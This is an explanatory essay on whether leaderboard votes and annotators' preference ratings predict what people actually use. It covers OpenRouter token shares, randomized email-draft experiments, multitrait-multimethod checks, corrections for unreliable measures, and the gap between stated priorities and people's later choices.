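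Still, a single snapshot is very little evidence, because usage changes quickly. The newer version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from about 7 trillion tokens to 35 trillion in a week, so a comparison seven days earlier would have looked different. Over longer periods, almost the whole list can change. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed that February. Together they had about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in September and about 60% in December.

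Arena scores and use would probably agree much better across all 427 models that Arena ranks than they do among the current favourites, because the full list includes many models from 2023 that very few people would still choose. Arena votes may be good at separating usable models from obsolete ones but much less good at predicting which of the usable ones will be popular.

That second task has become harder as the scores have bunched together. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between Arena's first and tenth models shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. They also found that use spread out, as measured by the effective number of models, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared token shares. Four models with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% of tokens and the others have 10% each, the effective number is 1.9.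 This number rose 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The increase is consistent with customers seeing less difference in quality and choosing for other reasons, though the two trends could have separate causes.

### Speed, defaults, contracts and agents

Speed matters more to a company whose customers wait for every reply than to someone comparing two answers. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host took 10% longer to start replying, it processed about 1% fewer tokens. A 10% higher price was associated with about 10% fewer tokens, so speed seems to matter less than price, at least for small differences between hosts of the same model. The popularity of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, suggests that speed and a low price together can attract a lot of use.

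A default or a special offer can have a much larger effect. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, it made deals with coding apps, and the model was free in Roo Code. Within a week it had a large share of OpenRouter's tokens. Use of the other leading models hardly changed, which suggests that people used the free model for new work instead of switching to it from other models.

Contracts limit which models people can use. Azure didn't sell Anthropic's models during the period Demirer and colleagues studied, so a company whose contract allowed it to buy only through Azure couldn't use Claude, even if its programmers preferred it. A global ranking of models by tokens used doesn't show which models each customer could buy.

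When automated agents use a model, it is also unclear whose preference the tokens reflect. A developer may choose a model once, and the software then sends it thousands of requests without anyone reading most of the replies. Some customers let a routing program choose the model for each request, and Raman and colleagues warn that their data include such traffic, which partly reflects the program's rules. An agent's developer may still have chosen carefully, since a bad model would waste money, but even a million requests that follow are evidence of only that one choice.

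### When a ranking changes what people use

Rankings can also affect use directly. A developer with no time to test 400 models may start with the top few on a leaderboard, and may never try the others if one of those works. Customers of an app built on that model then add to its token share without having compared it with other models.

Arena may strengthen this effect. According to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, Arena uses its votes to train products that route customers' requests to models. If these products favour models that win votes, arena scores and usage will move closer together, even if customers would have chosen differently. Agreement between the two would then be weaker evidence that votes predict what people want. OpenRouter's ranking could have a similar effect, since developers may assume a popular model is a safe choice.

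Scores may also influence which models exist. Raman and colleagues found that developers improved more in the categories where they trailed the leader. Each extra 10 points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement in the developer's next top model. They don't claim that the leaderboard caused this, because a company with a weakness in maths has reason to fix it anyway.

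To measure how much rankings affect adoption, a researcher would need a change in rank that didn't come from a change in the models. Leaderboards sometimes create one by changing their method. The French arena's adjustment for formatting and length, for example, moves some models dozens of places even though their answers stay the same. If a leaderboard suddenly introduced such an adjustment, and the models that rose were then used more while their prices stayed the same, the new ranking would be the most likely cause.

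## How can a preference dataset be tested against behaviour?

A team can test a preference dataset by randomly showing users either the output that annotators preferred or the one they rejected, then comparing what users do with each. Existing logs are a weaker test. If a product usually shows the answers that its reward model scores highly, its logs contain little information about what users would have done with the others.

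### An experiment with email drafts

Suppose a company wants to know whether annotators' choices between pairs of AI-drafted emails predict what its users send. It first needs to name the quality that the annotators should judge. "Better" is too vague, since a draft can be pleasant to read but unhelpful. If the company cares about usefulness, it could ask which draft would save the sender more work. It also needs a behaviour that depends on the same quality, such as whether the user sends the draft with at least 80% of its wording intact. Return visits would be a poor match because they depend on much more than one email.

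The ratings and the behaviour should concern the same drafts. When a user asks for an email, the system writes two drafts and shows her one at random. Annotators later compare both without knowing which one she saw or what she did with it. Nobody can observe what she would have done with the other draft, but over many requests the only systematic difference between the two groups is which draft they saw. The result is

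$$\text{effect} = \text{share of preferred drafts kept} - \text{share of rejected drafts kept}$$

If users keep 55% of the preferred drafts and 50% of the rejected ones, the difference is five percentage points, so the annotators' choices contain some information about which drafts users keep.

Asking a user to rate a draft just before she uses it could change what she does with it. If she has given it five stars, for example, she may be reluctant to rewrite it. Using a draft before rating it can also change the rating. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then said whether they preferred it, with any edits, to a paragraph of their own. If they made edits, we can't infer from that preference what they thought of the original.

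Leaving the ratings to annotators avoids both problems. If the company also wants users' own ratings, it can ask a random half of users to rate drafts and check whether the other half use the drafts differently. Ellis and Huang (2026) faced a similar risk in an experiment on instructing AI agents, reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Participants might have matched their later choices to the instructions they had written, so the researchers didn't tell them that those choices would be the benchmark for the agents.

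Before looking at any results, the company should write down which behaviour it will use and how large an effect would count as agreement. Otherwise it could try sending, copying, editing and returning until one of them happened to match the ratings. The effect size it chooses also affects how much data it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 50%, it needs about 1,560 requests in each group, or more if the same people make many of them. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% takes only about 385 in each group.

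The researchers in the paragraph-editing study planned to analyse how much writers edited, but edits were so rare and small that they instead analysed whether writers edited at all. They reported the change, which lets readers judge it. A small pilot could have revealed the problem earlier.

### Two qualities and two methods

Even if the experiment finds an effect, the annotators may have been judging pleasantness rather than usefulness, since users may also keep drafts because they are pleasant to read. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix helps separate the two, provided the company measures each quality through both ratings and user behaviour.

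The test could use common tasks, such as writing an email to decline a meeting, so that several people can rate or use each draft. Annotators would score every draft for usefulness and pleasantness. The share of users who kept the draft could measure usefulness, and the share who carried on chatting with the assistant after sending the email could roughly measure pleasantness.

The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same quality.

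| | Usefulness, rated | Pleasantness, rated | Usefulness, from use | Pleasantness, from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, rated | (0.60) | | | |
| Pleasantness, rated | 0.45 | (0.70) | | |
| Usefulness, from use | **0.30** | 0.12 | (0.50) | |
| Pleasantness, from use | 0.10 | **0.28** | 0.20 | (0.50) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest figures. The bold correlations should be clearly above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity, and higher than 0.12 and 0.10, the correlations between different qualities measured in different ways. This table passes all three checks.

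The last rule, which is harder to satisfy, is that the bold correlations should also be higher than those between different qualities measured in the same way. They are higher than the 0.20 for use but lower than the 0.45 for ratings. Annotators who liked a draft probably gave it high scores on both scales, so a reward model trained on the usefulness ratings would partly learn to reward pleasant emails. The company could try having different people rate each quality, or asking a more concrete question, such as how many minutes the draft would save.

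If the 0.30 and the 0.12 were swapped, the pleasantness ratings would better predict which drafts people kept. The diagnosis would then be either that the usefulness ratings measured something other than usefulness, or that people kept drafts for their tone.

These comparisons need a lot of drafts. With 100 drafts, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.47, so the true correlation might be no higher than the 0.12 beside it. With 1,000 drafts, the interval is 0.24 to 0.36.

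Two measures of the same trait can agree without clearly separating it from other traits. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 tests of this kind on language models that played users with particular personalities. Two measures of the same trait correlated significantly in 99% of the tests, with an average correlation of 0.73. But only 71% of the correlations were higher than those between different traits measured in the same way, and 68% of the tests met every criterion. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were among the hardest traits to separate, perhaps because they are similar.

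A fixed pass mark can be too strict for noisy data. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required correlations between measures of the same trait to exceed the other correlations by more than 0.40 on average. In the email example, the usefulness ratings and the measure based on use are so noisy that they would correlate at only about 0.55 even if the qualities behind them matched perfectly. With that much noise, hardly any comparison of ratings with use could pass.

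### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random errors in either measure lower the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without those errors:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}} = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.55$$

A moderate relationship between ratings and use may therefore look weak when both measures are noisy. *The reliability paradox* applies the same correction to four tests of people's ability to hold back a response, because low reliability could hide a link between the tests.

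The company can estimate how reliable ratings are by having annotators judge some drafts twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people are less likely to remember their answers. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. To estimate how reliable usage data is, the company can give each draft to two random groups with the same task and check whether both groups keep the same drafts.

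Single judgements are often unreliable. Earlier research cited in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found 73% to 77% agreement on summaries and 63% on helpful and harmless answers, where guessing would give 50%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons three days later. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only strong preferences to test models. The data was cleaner, but the test was easier because it left out close comparisons.

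Averaging ratings from several annotators makes them more reliable if the annotators' errors are independent. If one annotator's rating has a reliability of one-third, the average of three annotators' ratings has a reliability of 0.6, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.83. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people react to adverts in chatbot answers, preferences estimated from random halves of the data had a reliability of about 0.97.

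The correction can mislead because it is unstable when reliabilities are low. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though no correlation can exceed 1.

*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities as well as the correlation:

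$$SE^2 = \frac{s_r^2}{R_1R_2} + \frac{r^2}{4R_1R_2}\left(\frac{s_1^2}{R_1^2} + \frac{s_2^2}{R_2^2}\right)$$

Here *r* is the observed correlation, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities, and the *s* terms are their standard errors. If all three standard errors are 0.05, the corrected correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.74. The company should report that interval along with the observed correlation of 0.30.

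The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same user rates and uses a draft, her mood could affect both. Suppose mood accounts for 0.10 of the observed 0.30. The correction would still give 0.55, although the right answer would be 0.20 divided by the same square root, or about 0.37.

Disagreement between annotators may also reflect differences in taste. If some like formal emails and others like chatty ones, treating their disagreement as error makes the ratings seem less reliable than they are. The correction also can't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer drafts.

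Even if the correction is accurate, the 0.55 only estimates how closely the underlying qualities are related. A developer who wants to predict use from its existing ratings should rely on the uncorrected 0.30, because those ratings contain error.

### Finding the cause of a gap

If ratings and use disagree, the company can collect new ratings that differ from the old ones in a single respect.

| What changes | Original ratings | New ratings |
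|---|---|---|
| Person | Annotators judge the drafts | Users of the product judge the same drafts |
| Task | Annotators pick the better draft | Annotators prepare each draft for sending, then pick |
| Moment | People rate a draft on first reading | People rate it again after the recipient has replied |
| Cost | The choice has no consequences | People have to send the draft they pick |
| Information | People see only the request | People also see who the recipient is and earlier emails |

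If changing one condition brings the ratings much closer to how people use the outputs, that condition probably accounts for part of the gap. The company should randomly assign people to the old and new conditions wherever it can.

When people rate an answer can matter, because some faults appear only when they try to use it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated chatbot answers and could rate them again later. Some changed their ratings after running the code or testing an idea. But only 71 of the 182 conversations had both ratings, and people with a reason to change their minds may have been more likely to give the second one.

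General preferences can change too. *PRISM-X* showed 530 people the description of an ideal AI they had written about two years earlier and let them revise it. They changed about 57 characters on average. That figure probably overstates how stable their preferences were, because leaving old text alone is easier than writing a new answer.

Information about a text can create a preference by itself. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose between research abstracts written by people, by AI, or by people and then edited by AI. When readers knew which was which, 55% chose the AI-edited version, but readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. *LLMAdBench* similarly isolates the effect of information by collecting comparisons of the same answers with and without a label on the advert.

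Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that work together. Suppose that in 55% of pairs, annotators prefer the draft that users are more likely to keep. Telling annotators about the recipient might raise this to 57%, as might making them send the draft they pick. Doing both might raise it to 68%, if people pay attention to the recipient only when they have to deal with the reply. The company should therefore also test the most plausible causes together.

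### Removing annotators who seem careless

Teams can also look for unreliable ratings in data they already have. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance of the person's ratings of random prompts}}$$

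The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts. For this test they drew five annotators at a time, because developers often have only a few ratings per item.

The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of removing the less consistent annotators. In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 17 changed verdicts when they used only the more consistent half and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The total of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure came from that total, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half would be a useful comparison, because it would probably change some close verdicts too.

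The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it compares ratings of different prompts. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods has a higher variance within the theme than one who gives both prompts 90, but may have read the prompts more carefully.

Ghafouri and colleagues have more direct evidence of unstable judgement from three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. The same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This evidence depends on one researcher's view of which prompts were equivalent.

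None of this shows whose ratings are closer to what people do with AI outputs. The annotators judged prompts rather than AI answers, and there was no use of answers to observe. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Chatbot users are harder to check for carelessness, because a company can't easily ask them to judge the same answers twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a method for products that sometimes show two answers and ask the user to pick one. The answers come from two models, A and B, of which A is usually better. Then

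$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would pick A, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick A in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and one with an attentiveness of 0.2 in about 27. Chance would typically move either count by three or four, so 50 comparisons are enough to separate most of these users.

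Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, with a reward model making the attentive choices. They trained a language model on the resulting data, and it beat its untrained version 60% of the time. When they kept only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, this rose to 64%. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then each pick answer A half the time.

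Real users may also differ in taste, which the simulation left out. Someone who prefers model B's short answers might pick A half the time and look as if she were clicking at random. Behaviour could help distinguish her from someone who is. If she regularly copies the answers she picks into her work, she probably isn't careless, and removing her votes would make the data less representative.

### Stated priorities and later choices

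People's general descriptions of what they want can be a poor guide to how they judge particular outputs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants said how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Chen and colleagues call the ratings revealed preferences, but the ratings are stated preferences, as the general descriptions are, because PRISM doesn't record whether anyone used the answers.

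The researchers first measured seven qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality. People who cared more about a quality barely gave more credit for it. For each standard deviation increase in how important a quality was to someone, a one standard deviation increase in its text measure raised their rating by only 0.09 points more, with a standard error of 0.08. This result alone doesn't show that people don't know what they want.

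But most of the text measures were poor. The factuality measure, for example, barely correlated with how factual people thought an answer was. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, the figure rose to 0.93. When they paired people's priorities with the wrong qualities, such as factuality with opinions of a model's creativity, the average fell to −0.06. This is the same kind of check as the unmatched correlations in the email table, and it suggests that people's stated priorities mean something specific.

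Even so, priorities mattered much less than length, which the survey hadn't covered. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. People whose comments in other conversations asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length.

Chen and colleagues wrote an analysis plan in advance but didn't register it publicly. Their main planned test was the comparison using the text measures. They treated the comparison between the two kinds of measure as exploratory, so its result needs repeating on new data.

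Chen and colleagues estimated how much each person valued features such as length, separately from two random halves of that person's conversations. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average, which is extremely low reliability. Using all the conversations might raise the reliability to about 0.04, but Spearman's correction would then multiply any observed correlation by about five or more, so collecting more conversations per person would be a better remedy. The reasons people gave for their choices were much more consistent, correlating at 0.55 to 0.76 between halves.

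Ellis and Huang observed choices with money at stake. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. One agent received only the person's first choices and another only the instructions. The researchers paid a bonus based on one lottery, which could come from an agent's decisions or the person's own later choices, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write clear instructions.

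| What the agent received | Share of later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided the choices weren't easy. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and the AI's averaged 1,546, so people seem to have left out useful information.

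However, the first choices had an advantage because the test consisted of more choices of the same kind, and the AI-written instructions also came from those first choices. Lotteries are also simpler than emails, because everything that matters about them is on the screen. The three-point difference may not carry over to AI outputs.

Ellis and Huang also asked people which agent they wanted to decide for them. Where one agent did better than the other, only 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly different from guessing. So a company can't tell just by asking a user whether ratings, instructions or past choices best predict her behaviour.
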